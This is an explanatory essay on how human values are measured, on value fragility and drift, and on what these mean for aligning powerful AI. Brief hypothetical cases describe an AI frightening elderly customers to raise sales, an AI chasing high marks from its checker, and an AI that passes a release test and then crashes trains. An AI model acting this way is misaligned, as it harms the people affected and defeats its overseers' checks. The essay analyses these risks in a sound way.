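# Fragile, Changing and Conflicting Human Values and the Risks of Powerful AI

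## What values are, how they are measured and how AI enters

Human values are the general goals and standards that people and societies use to rank options across many situations, such as honesty, safety, pleasure, equality and respect for tradition. Psychologists have built questionnaires about them since the 1930s, and political scientists have surveyed them around the world since 1981. Values now matter for a practical reason too, because companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are meant to do what people want. This raises the question of how much depends on what people want and on how that changes. Much of the evidence that people cite about values is about opinions, habits or social rules, so it helps to distinguish values from these first.

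### Values, attitudes, norms and preferences

Suppose a woman named Anna values honesty. She supports a law that would make government ministers publish their meetings with lobbyists. When a friend asks what she thought of his first novel, she tells him she loved it, although she gave up on page 40.

Anna's honesty is a value because it applies at work, in politics and among friends. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory is the most widely used in the field, distinguishes values from narrower things by this reach across situations. Her support for the law is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular object. Attitudes are a poor guide to the values behind them, because someone who cares nothing for honesty might back the same law to embarrass the government.

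A preference is a ranking of the particular options a person faces. On Saturday Anna would rather spare her friend's feelings than tell him the truth. A norm is a shared rule about what people may or must do, which others enforce by approving and disapproving. Among Anna's friends the norm is to praise a first novel, and she could follow it without valuing anything in it. Behaviour is what a person does, such as Anna's lie to her friend.

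The lie is probably consistent with Anna valuing honesty. On Schwartz's account, almost any act bears on several values at once, and the trade-off among them guides the act. Another possibility, which Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, is that values shape how a person interprets a situation before she chooses anything. Anna may never have seen the conversation as a test of honesty. Or she may take honesty to mean not deceiving people for gain, since, as Steinert points out, two people can both endorse honesty and interpret it differently. But if Anna lied whenever it suited her, it would be odd to say that she values honesty.

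An AI meant to serve Anna would conclude that she likes flattery if it learned from her conduct, but if it learned from her stated principles, it would tell the novelist the truth and Anna would lose a friend.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, derived ten basic values from three things every human group must do: meet its members' bodily needs, coordinate their actions, and survive. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, where the last value is next to the first.

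| Basic value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one sees often | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
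| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

Neighbouring values express similar motives, and a person can often pursue them in a single act. Opposite values tend to conflict. Self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, because pursuing one's own success tends to obstruct helping others, and openness to change conflicts with conservation. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but somewhat hinder hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. People can still hold opposite values, acting on them at different times and in different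 settings.

The evidence for the circle comes from asking people how important many specific values are to them, then plotting the values so that those with similar patterns of response lie close together. Schwartz reports the same basic arrangement in samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, but most of the samples consisted of students or schoolteachers, and only 16 represented a whole nation or region. To check for missing values, researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered in their own cultures, and these fell where the theory predicted. Schwartz concedes that no test could settle whether the list is complete.

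The circle is meant to describe a universal pattern of compatibility and conflict among values, though people differ a great deal in which values they put first.

Schwartz lists "honest" under benevolence, along with "helpful", "forgiving" and "loyal". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out a later refinement that splits benevolence into dependability (being reliable and trustworthy) and caring (devotion to the welfare of people close to you). Anna's lie brought these two into conflict, although they are about as close together on the circle as two values can be. So the circle describes which priorities tend to go together across many people and many acts, but it doesn't predict which value a person will act on in a particular situation or guarantee that neighbouring values won't conflict.

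Schwartz built several questionnaires on the theory. In the first, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 abstract terms such as "equality", which is hard for people with little schooling. In the later Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of people, such as someone to whom it is important to be rich, and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz and colleagues simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The European Social Survey, a recurring survey across Europe, adopted a 21-item version.

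Some people say that everything is important to them, so researchers usually correct for how each person uses the scale. One way is a subtraction:

priority of a value = average answer on that value's items − average answer on all 21 items

Suppose two people both average 5 on benevolence, on a scale where 6 is the closest match. If the first averages 5 across all values, her priority for benevolence is 0. If the second averages 3 across all values, his is +2, and he is much more likely than she is to put benevolence first when it conflicts with something else he cares about.

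The short version measures any one person's values only roughly. It has just two or three items per value, and their average reliability (a statistic that approaches 1 when the items for a value agree closely) is 0.57. The newest version, which has 57 items, averages 0.77 for the same ten values. The short version works better for comparing large groups than its reliability suggests. All ten values could be distinguished in 79 percent of the samples Schwartz examined, though these were large samples from fairly rich countries.

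### The World Values Survey and its two dimensions

The World Values Survey starts from nations, whereas Schwartz started from individuals and their motives. Since 1981, its teams have used a standard questionnaire to interview representative national samples about religion, family, work, politics, tolerance and other topics. They had completed seven waves by 2020. The eighth began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies in *WVS World Values Survey*. The project has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*.

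World Values Survey interviewers usually visit people at home, according to WVS Indonesia. However, the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland* describes questionnaires sent by post in 2019. For the fifth wave, the minimum was usually 1,200 completed interviews per country, according to the survey catalogue IHSN. Those interviewed were residents aged 18 or over in private households, which excluded people living in prisons or barracks.

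The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these answers to map the world's cultures on two axes. They used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) define the first axis as running from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies at the traditional end stress religion, deference to authority, family ties and national pride, and reject divorce and abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first and show little trust or tolerance of outsiders, while those at the self-expression end stress individual freedom and quality of life.

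Behind each axis are five survey measures, which the Institute for Futures Studies lists in *Inglehart's values*:

- For traditional against secular-rational values: the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, whether more respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn at home.
- For survival against self-expression values: happiness, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, trust in other people, and a choice of national priorities among order, more say for the people, fighting rising prices and free speech.

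By the definitions above, several of these aren't values. Happiness is a feeling, trust is partly a belief about how other people behave, and a view on abortion is an attitude. None of the ten measures would detect Anna's honesty. The map is better read as a summary of how national outlooks, including values, differ.

The map is a good summary, though. Inglehart and Welzel predicted where 64 societies would fall on it from national income, the make-up of the workforce, years under communist rule and religious or colonial heritage. They count 12 of these as a real test because nobody had surveyed them before. On average, a society's predicted and actual positions fitted inside a circle covering less than two percent of the map.

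The effects of economics and heritage on values are hard to separate. Economic factors alone account for 76 percent of the differences between countries on the survival axis, and heritage alone accounts for 53 percent, but together they account for only 79 percent. They overlap because historically Protestant countries, for example, also tend to be rich. Inglehart and Welzel argue that economic development changes values. If they are right, an AI that made a society much richer would also change the values it was meant to serve.

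Schwartz criticizes the question on national priorities more sharply, citing an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". The swap substantially changed how many respondents counted as "materialist", meaning they put economic and physical security first. More respondents count as materialist with the jobs item when unemployment is high, and with the prices item when inflation is high. Part of what looks like a shift in deep values may therefore be a response to current economic conditions.

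### What the surveys cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence is what people say about themselves, often to a stranger interviewing them at home. People who fear the police, or even just their neighbours, have a reason to give the safe answer. Schwartz addresses a milder worry, that people pay lip service to values they don't hold. He cites studies in Finland and Israel in which the desire to look good was unrelated to how people rated their values, and research linking those ratings to voting, career choice and delinquency. This is decent evidence that the answers mean something, but it doesn't tell us much about countries where a wrong answer is dangerous. And even if values and behaviour are linked across thousands of people, any one person may still act against the values they report.

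Comparing countries brings a further problem. If people in one country need a stronger commitment than people in another before they tick "very much like me", equal averages will hide unequal values. Statisticians can test for this, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports such a test on the 21-item questionnaire. The analysis could separate only seven values, and even for those, the comparison of national averages failed the test. *Clusters of cultures* describes a wider dispute over whether averaging individual answers can reveal a culture's values at all. Findings about how values relate to each other within a country are better supported than rankings of countries.

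The surveys also don't usually follow the same people over time. *Cultural values* notes that each respondent in the combined data from the World Values Survey and its European sister study took part in only one wave. A country's average can change because people changed their minds, or because older people died and younger people with different values replaced them. Boukes, in *World Value Survey*, describes an exception, a Dutch panel that allows researchers to compare the same person's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

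The most important limit of questionnaires here is that people answer based on the world they live in now. A questionnaire can record how Anna ranks honesty and kindness today, but not how she would rank them if software wrote most of her messages.

### How AI enters

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, including in situations its developers never tested. This definition leaves open whose intentions should count and whether those intentions are good.

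Because of that second gap, it helps to distinguish human-directed AI, which carries out what some person or institution wants, from standalone AI, which pursues goals that no person gave it or would endorse. The distinction depends on where the goal comes from, not on how closely anyone supervises the work. A system that runs a company's accounts unsupervised for a month is still human-directed if it does what the company wants. Human-directed AI can also do terrible things if the person directing it wants them.

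An AI system can pursue goals that people gave it and also act in ways that nobody chose. Suppose a firm tells an AI to raise sales, and the AI discovers that frightening elderly customers works well. The firm chose the goal but not the method, though if its managers find out and keep quiet, they share responsibility for the method too. Or an AI might follow instructions in ordinary work while also pursuing a goal that its training instilled by accident, such as getting high marks from whoever checks its output. In such cases, it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the harm came from what people chose or from what the AI learned.

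By late 2026, AI systems write software, do research, browse the web and send messages on people's behalf, often for hours with little supervision. Methods for checking what goals they actually pursue are still imperfect. With these systems, a person or government that once needed many people to carry out a bad idea now needs somewhat fewer.

Four properties of human values bear on how that goes:

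- Fragility: a future optimised for slightly wrong values might lose most of what matters.
- Drift: values can change without good reasons for the change.
- Conflict: societies, fellow citizens and even a single person can have incompatible priorities.
- Lock-in: one set of values could become dominant and very hard to change.

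## What it means to call human values fragile

People who call human values fragile may mean either of two things. The fragility of value is the claim that a powerful AI whose goals include all but one of our values could produce a future worth very little. Value instability is the claim that people's own values may shift, or guide them badly, in situations unlike those that formed them.

Either could be true without the other. An AI might copy Anna's values slightly wrong even if Anna never wavers, or it might copy them perfectly and then put her in situations where they are no use to her.

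### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morals shape it. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.
- A mind that wants good feelings, but doesn't care whether they match reality, feels as if it has made great discoveries and helped its friends, and does neither.
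- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this one is possible.)

He doesn't think every omission would be this bad, only that more than one would be. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Human values have many components that don't reduce to one another.
2. Some components are essential, so that without them the rest are worth almost nothing.
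3. A mind that lacks an essential component won't acquire it on its own.
4. Something will optimise the future very hard.
5. Its goals will lack at least one essential component.

Schwartz's surveys fit the idea that values have many components, at least as people report them. Yudkowsky's case that a mind that lacks a value won't acquire it is fairly strong. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake. Most goal-seeking systems would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it. A mind like that wouldn't see its lack of boredom as a mistake, because it would judge its goals by those same goals. An AI trained on human writing will know that people hate repetition, but that doesn't mean it will hate repetition too.

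The claim that some components are essential is more doubtful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept endless repeated bliss, or perfect experiences inside a simulation. He dislikes simulated bliss but still thinks a universe full of it would be worth a lot.

Carlsmith has also done the most to separate the thesis from its neighbours. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, drops the reference to humans and defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He distinguishes several variants and related claims:

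- Fragility of human value: extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to futures that are worthless by human standards.
- General fragility: a future optimised for one agent's values is worth little to any agent with slightly different values, whether or not either is human.
- Non-convergent reflection: people with slightly different psychologies would still have different values after thinking them through.
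- Multipolar fragility: a future shaped by many agents, none of whom has exactly your values, is worth little to you.

General fragility and non-convergent reflection are independent claims. People might never agree, even after reflection, and still be content with each other's ideal futures. But if both claims are true, your neighbour's ideal future is close to worthless by your values.

The main general argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. For example, exam marks track knowledge fairly well in an ordinary class, but a student with a perfect score may have stolen the paper. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out the argument roughly as follows. Slightly wrong values agree with the right ones across the options people normally consider, but a powerful optimiser searches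 far more options, and the agreement breaks down among these. The option that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better, by the right values, than an option picked at random.

Carlsmith says this isn't conclusive, because someone still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. Human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component and leave the rest intact, and training may rarely produce errors like that.

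Grace's objection is good, but it applies best to systems that imitate. An image generator produces typical faces. If you asked instead for the image that scores highest on some measure of "face", you might get something much stranger.

### A worked example

Suppose Anna has 30 free hours a week and cares about friends, learning and rest. She hands her calendar to an AI that accounts for friends and learning but not rest. The AI starts from an equal split and moves hours from rest to the other two. The table gives two scores for her week, the product of the three amounts and the sum of their square roots.

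| Friends, learning, rest | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 9.49 |
| 13, 13, 4 | 676 | 9.21 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 392 | 8.90 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 0 | 7.75 |

If the value of Anna's week is the product, the AI's mistake destroys all of it. If the value is the sum of the square roots, the same mistake destroys 18 percent, which is bad but not catastrophic. So whether an omission ruins everything depends on how goods combine. It also depends on how hard the AI optimises, because an AI that stopped at 13, 13, 4 would leave Anna with two thirds of the value even under the product rule.

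The sum looks safe partly because rest can't fall below zero. Suppose the AI can also schedule meetings while Anna should be asleep, and each lost hour of sleep lowers the score by one point. If the AI takes 20 hours of her sleep, she gets 25 hours with friends, 25 of learning and −20 of rest. The score is 5 + 5 − 20 = −10, which is worse than an empty calendar.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could give up some of that attribute to gain more of one in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this needn't be bad in itself. They also work out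 when the loss has no limit, which requires that omitted attributes can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a company that checked early would conclude that everything was fine. They also show that, at least in theory, people can end up better off if they keep revising the objective as they see the results.

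An AI can also go wrong by considering something but misjudging its value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model an AI that must pass a test before its makers release it. To pass, the AI can disagree with people about no more than a certain share of possible outcomes. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four outcomes. It values three exactly as people do but rates the fourth, a collision, as perfect. If the test tolerates one error in four, the AI passes and then crashes the trains.

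Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong valuation can be enough for disaster, however many outcomes there are. The more outcomes people regard as perfect, the more errors it takes to guarantee disaster. If 20 of 100 outcomes are perfect, an AI must misjudge at least 21 before optimisation is certain to lead to the worst one, because it has to undervalue all 20 perfect outcomes and overvalue a terrible one.

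These theorems show that disastrous goals could pass the test, but not how often training would produce such goals, so they don't refute Grace's point about noses.

Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard an AI optimises, and they mention quantilizers, which pick at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 options and wrongly rates one terrible option as the best. A maximiser would certainly choose it, while a quantilizer picking from the top 10 percent would have a 1 percent chance of doing so. Over 100 such choices, the quantilizer would still have about a 63 percent chance of picking a terrible option at least once.

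### Which rule fits human values?

The research organisation Forethought favours something like the product rule. Its *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) offers a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the model to hundreds of factors, in which case the average future would have a vanishingly small fraction of the value of a near-best one.

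The assumption that the factors are independent matters a lot. If a society that gets one factor right tends to get the others right too, the average future is worth more. In the extreme case where all five factors always move together, it is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, over five times as much as when they are independent.

In ordinary life, some goods seem to multiply the value of the rest, while others add to it. Without consciousness, nothing else in Anna's life would be worth anything to her, so consciousness looks like a factor in a product. Music looks more like an item in a sum. Forethought's example is somewhere in between. A person whose life is going very well apart from chronic pain may have a life that is closer to the average than to the best, but still not worthless.

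It also matters what "losing most of the value" means. Forethought defines value using gambles: the best achievable future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than having the other future for certain. Most people would probably refuse that coin flip if the certain future held a hundred billion free and happy people, living at peace with nature on a restored Earth and beyond. If they are right, that future has at least half of all the value we could achieve, and the target isn't so narrow.

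Forethought concedes that its view isn't intuitively obvious, but argues that few plausible moral theories are easily satisfied. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. One might take this as a reason to aim for the other galaxies, or to doubt that value grows in proportion to resources.

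Either way, a future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one can still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might also have only a tiny fraction of that value. But the futures Yudkowsky describes are supposed to be dull and pointless in themselves, so arguments for Forethought's claim don't automatically support his.

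### Does the argument apply to other people?

If small differences in values are ruinous, then differences between people should worry us too. Carlsmith points out that extremal Goodhart, as usually stated, sets no minimum size for the difference and isn't specific to machines. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about a lot today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which pleasure is best.

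The logic even applies to one person over time. Reading a book or falling in love slightly changes a person's values. By this reasoning, Anna shouldn't trust the person she will be next year with the future, let alone her great-grandchildren.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, but that anyone who uses the argument against AI needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to people. In his next essay, he says that calling a person "misaligned" in this sense would mean we couldn't trust them to optimise the universe hard for the values they would hold on reflection. That standard of trust is very high, and IT departments, parliaments and marriages function without people meeting it.

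One possible answer is that people mostly disagree about how much things matter, whereas Yudkowsky's examples leave out a value entirely. Suppose Anna's friend Ben plans her 30 hours using the product rule. He cares about friends, learning and rest, but multiplies by the hours for friends twice. He would choose 15 hours for friends and 7.5 each for learning and rest, which Anna scores at 844 out of 1,000. Ben's different priorities lower her score by 16 percent, while the AI's omission reduced it to zero. But if Ben multiplied by the hours for friends ten times, he would choose 25, 2.5 and 2.5, and Anna's score would fall to 156.

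Schwartz found that people across many countries recognise the same ten values but rank them differently, which is some evidence that human disagreements are more like Ben's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can agree on a word like "pleasure" in a questionnaire and still disagree in the ways that would matter under extreme optimisation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point about two people who have both become classical utilitarians. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

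People roughly agree on values today, but they have done little moral reflection so far, so this is little evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they are all close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. Carlsmith likewise calls agreement after reflection a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

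A better answer is that people don't usually get to optimise everything. Carlsmith argues that we live together partly through shared values and partly because laws, rivals and limited power stop anyone from becoming dictator. A commenter on his essay adds that if agents with different values were bad for us just by existing, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a reason to doubt that every newcomer with different values is a threat, but it offers little reassurance if one newcomer gets all the power.

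People who share power can also trade. In Forethought's example, those who want a pleasant and familiar society take the Milky Way, those who want the greatest total happiness take the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. Partly because of arguments like these, the philosopher William MacAskill has raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of its potential to between 5 and 10 percent. Both numbers are guesses, but the increase makes sense.

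So the fragility argument mostly extends to other people if one person gets to optimise the universe, but mostly fails if many people share power and bargain. Our descendants are a harder case because they can't trade with us once we are dead and will have no need to. Past generations left the future to their children anyway, but those children could do little that was irreversible.

### Dai's argument about people

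The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks that even if an AI did exactly what people wanted, the people themselves could make things go badly. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists ways this could happen. AI might give people power that corrupts them or reveals what they were already like, and it might manipulate them, on purpose or by accident.

Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems. A system that does well on data like its training data often does badly on unfamiliar data, a problem called distributional shift. Attackers can also create adversarial examples, such as images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Dai argues that evolution and upbringing likewise shaped human values on a narrow range of situations. Outside that range, those values may no longer apply, or may give essentially random answers. He suspects that people behave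 sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in the situations surrounding it.

One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious evolve by accident. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if you save it first but never plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on another machine? Most people's instincts give little guidance here, and never switching it off isn't a safe default either, since that could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

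A well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values. It could give them new powers faster than their moral habits can adapt, offer entertainment they can't resist, or sincerely make a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even without bad intentions, an AI that tries to find out what Anna most wants may, in effect, search for whatever gets the strongest "yes" out of her, which is close to how an attacker finds an adversarial example.

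Deliberate manipulation may be easier still, because whoever wants to change Anna's mind can check whether it worked. An AI that defends her has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and success at that is much harder to define. Experiments have to measure how much AI conversations actually change people's minds.

One objection to the comparison is that people can notice when a situation is strange and stop to think. Human reasoning has coped with cities, aircraft and tax law, none of which existed when it evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it got right. Dai replies that instinct and reasoning can check each other but may also err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. He cites Nazism and cults as cases where neither protected people from the influence of others, even without AI.

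### Does reflection correct values?

Dai's claim that values can fail needs a standard of failure. If Anna's values are whatever she wants at the time, they can't be wrong. A natural standard is what she would endorse after careful thought, although her values may conflict even then. This standard depends heavily on whether careful thought improves values.

The hopeful view is that people who start with somewhat distorted values would correct them and arrive at the same good values, much as a marble dropped anywhere in a wide bowl rolls to the bottom. Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, discusses a version of this idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies to corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people correct it. Christiano argues that even if such an AI has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would like that idea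 to be more accurate, so small errors should shrink.

Dai objects that this only brings the AI closer to its overseer, whose own values may be distorted. The overseer might put too much weight on a current ideology. Worse, they might revise their views badly, for example by hiring advisers who agree with them or punishing people who don't. They might also make an innocent mistake in a new situation.

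One commenter suggested that the bowl is thick in some directions and thin in others, which seems right. How wrong someone is at the start matters less than whether reflection makes them more or less wrong. Someone with badly mistaken opinions who welcomes criticism may well end up with good ones, while someone who is nearly right but silences critics may get steadily worse. If each round of reflection removes a tenth of the remaining error, about 12 percent of it is left after 20 rounds. If each round adds a tenth instead, the error grows to nearly seven times its original size.

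The same commenter hoped for an AI that works out values roughly as people do and keeps checking its reasoning for mistakes. If it started close enough to our position, it might remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones. In a more recent comment, Dai says that getting everyone to agree on how to reflect would require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works. He adds that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and that few will admit this because doing so would lower their status. If he is right, more discussion could make people more extreme without making them wiser.

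Another critic thinks Dai has things backwards and that reflection is the dangerous part. Someone may build a grand theory on which killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and if anything stops them, it is a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai first responded that gut feelings come from too narrow a range of experience to be trusted outside it. He later suggested treating gut feelings and reflection as checks on each other.

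That seems the better position, and the two examples suggest when to rely on feeling and when to rely on careful reasoning. Mass killing is an old kind of act even when the theory behind it is new, so a strong feeling against it deserves more trust than a clever argument for it. People have no old feelings to guide them with the creatures in the computer game, so they would have to think slowly and avoid doing anything they couldn't undo.

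## How fast values change in adults, generations and nations

Wei Dai worries that AI could give people new powers faster than their moral habits can adapt. How likely this is depends partly on how fast values change, which researchers have studied through decades of surveys.

In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later the opinion had become so rare that the organisers of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey (2020) recount in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. An opinion can fade from a country in three ways:

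- Adults change their minds.
- Older people die, and younger people who grew up in different conditions take their place. Sociologists call this generational (or cohort) replacement, and it can transform a country in which no adult ever changes her mind.
- An event such as a war or a recession moves people of all ages at once. The effect may last or fade.

Generational replacement can change national opinion only slowly. If adult life runs from 18 to 80, about 1.6 percent of adults are replaced each year, or 16 percent in a decade. If 80 percent of new adults support something that only 30 percent of the people they replace supported, national support rises by about 8 points in ten years. Over thirty years roughly half of all adults are replaced, so replacement alone could have ended support for the marriage ban only if nearly all its supporters in 1972 were in the older half of the adult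 population. More likely, some adults also changed their minds, or stopped telling interviewers what they thought.

It is often unclear whether people's values differ because of their age or their generation. Young people tend to care more about excitement than older people do (Setionago, 2026, *How your personal values change as you age*). They might grow out of it, or they might belong to a generation that will still want excitement at 70. A single survey can't settle this, because everyone of the same age was also born at the same time. Researchers can learn more by following the same people for years.

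### Updating and settled dispositions

Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person answers the same question every couple of years. In the active updating model, anything that changes her answer becomes part of her new starting point:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the settled dispositions model, she has a stable tendency that she formed before the study began, and events push her away from it only for a while:

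answer now = settled disposition + temporary influences

Suppose an interviewer asks Anna how much she agrees, on a scale from 1 to 4, that a working mother can be as close to her children as a mother who stays at home. Anna says 2 in 2008 and 4 in 2010. The updating model predicts another 4 in 2012, because her latest answer already reflects everything that influenced her before. In the settled model, both answers are equally good evidence of her underlying disposition, so the best prediction is their average, 3.

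With three answers each from many people, researchers can estimate which model fits better:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is the same constant for everyone, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative and the settled model fits. The closer φ gets to 1, the stronger the evidence that changes persist.

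Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 items on attitudes, beliefs and habits from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, when interviewers questioned three groups of adults, each three times over four years. For most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of those changes had been lasting, about 129 would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, under 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number may be about 37, still less than 2 percent, since some people who had changed for good would also be among the 129.

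On most items, by one count, fewer than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share was no higher than 5 percent on any item.

That first method judged the models only by how well they predicted the third answer. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted the models to all three answers and analysed each group separately, for a total of 536 three-wave data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of these and the updating model in 16 percent, and 13 percent were inconclusive. The results pointed to settled dispositions in all three groups for 69 items, and to updating in all three groups for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result suggests that the method works, because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

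The 2020 equation would miss an event that moved everyone by the same amount, because α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. The later analysis partly addresses this problem. A model in which neither individuals nor the national average changed, apart from temporary ups and downs, fitted 83 percent of the data sets acceptably, so most of what the survey measures barely changed over four years.

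Gay rights are the best-known exception. All six survey items on them showed lasting change among adults, in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians publicly endorsed same-sex marriage. American opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent change mainly to generational replacement.

The 2020 study found its strongest sign of updating in confidence in the people running the executive branch, among respondents whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president. These respondents were judging a different administration the second time, so their answers could change a lot even if their values didn't. Views on gay rights may change in a similar way. A man who has always valued family and fairness might come to support same-sex marriage because he now sees gay couples as families.

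Most of the 183 items are about attitudes and habits, so they are indirect evidence about values. If people's attitudes on dozens of subjects keep returning to where they were, their values are probably stable too. When attitudes change, it's much less clear that values changed with them.

On some subjects, how much people change depends on their age. Respondents over 30 showed no sign of lasting change in whether they thought people can be trusted or whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Older people changed more than younger people on a few items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that some questions don't come up until later in life.

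### What longer studies find

If 1 percent of adults made a lasting change in their values every two years, about 18 percent would have made at least one after 40 years, assuming everyone was equally likely to change in each two-year period. Slow change could therefore matter over a lifetime and still be nearly undetectable in a four-year study.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer-running panel studies from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like. Lersch's model let each person follow their own straight line, so someone could drift steadily in one direction throughout the study. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fit best for 297 of the measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the original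 updating model for none.

So adults do change, but only slightly. The average change in Lersch's data was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Fifty years of change at that rate, always in the same direction, would move her to about the 64th.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two camps mostly agree on the facts. They say that with enough people and enough years, researchers will detect some change on almost anything, so they should measure how much people change instead of counting the items on which they change. In their own analysis of 609 items from seven surveys, change within people was usually small compared with the differences between people when the surveys began. In the United States, college graduates changed less than other people. Kiley and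 Vaisey, who belong to one of the camps, co-wrote the paper, so this attempt to reconcile the two comes from one side, but Lersch's numbers support it.

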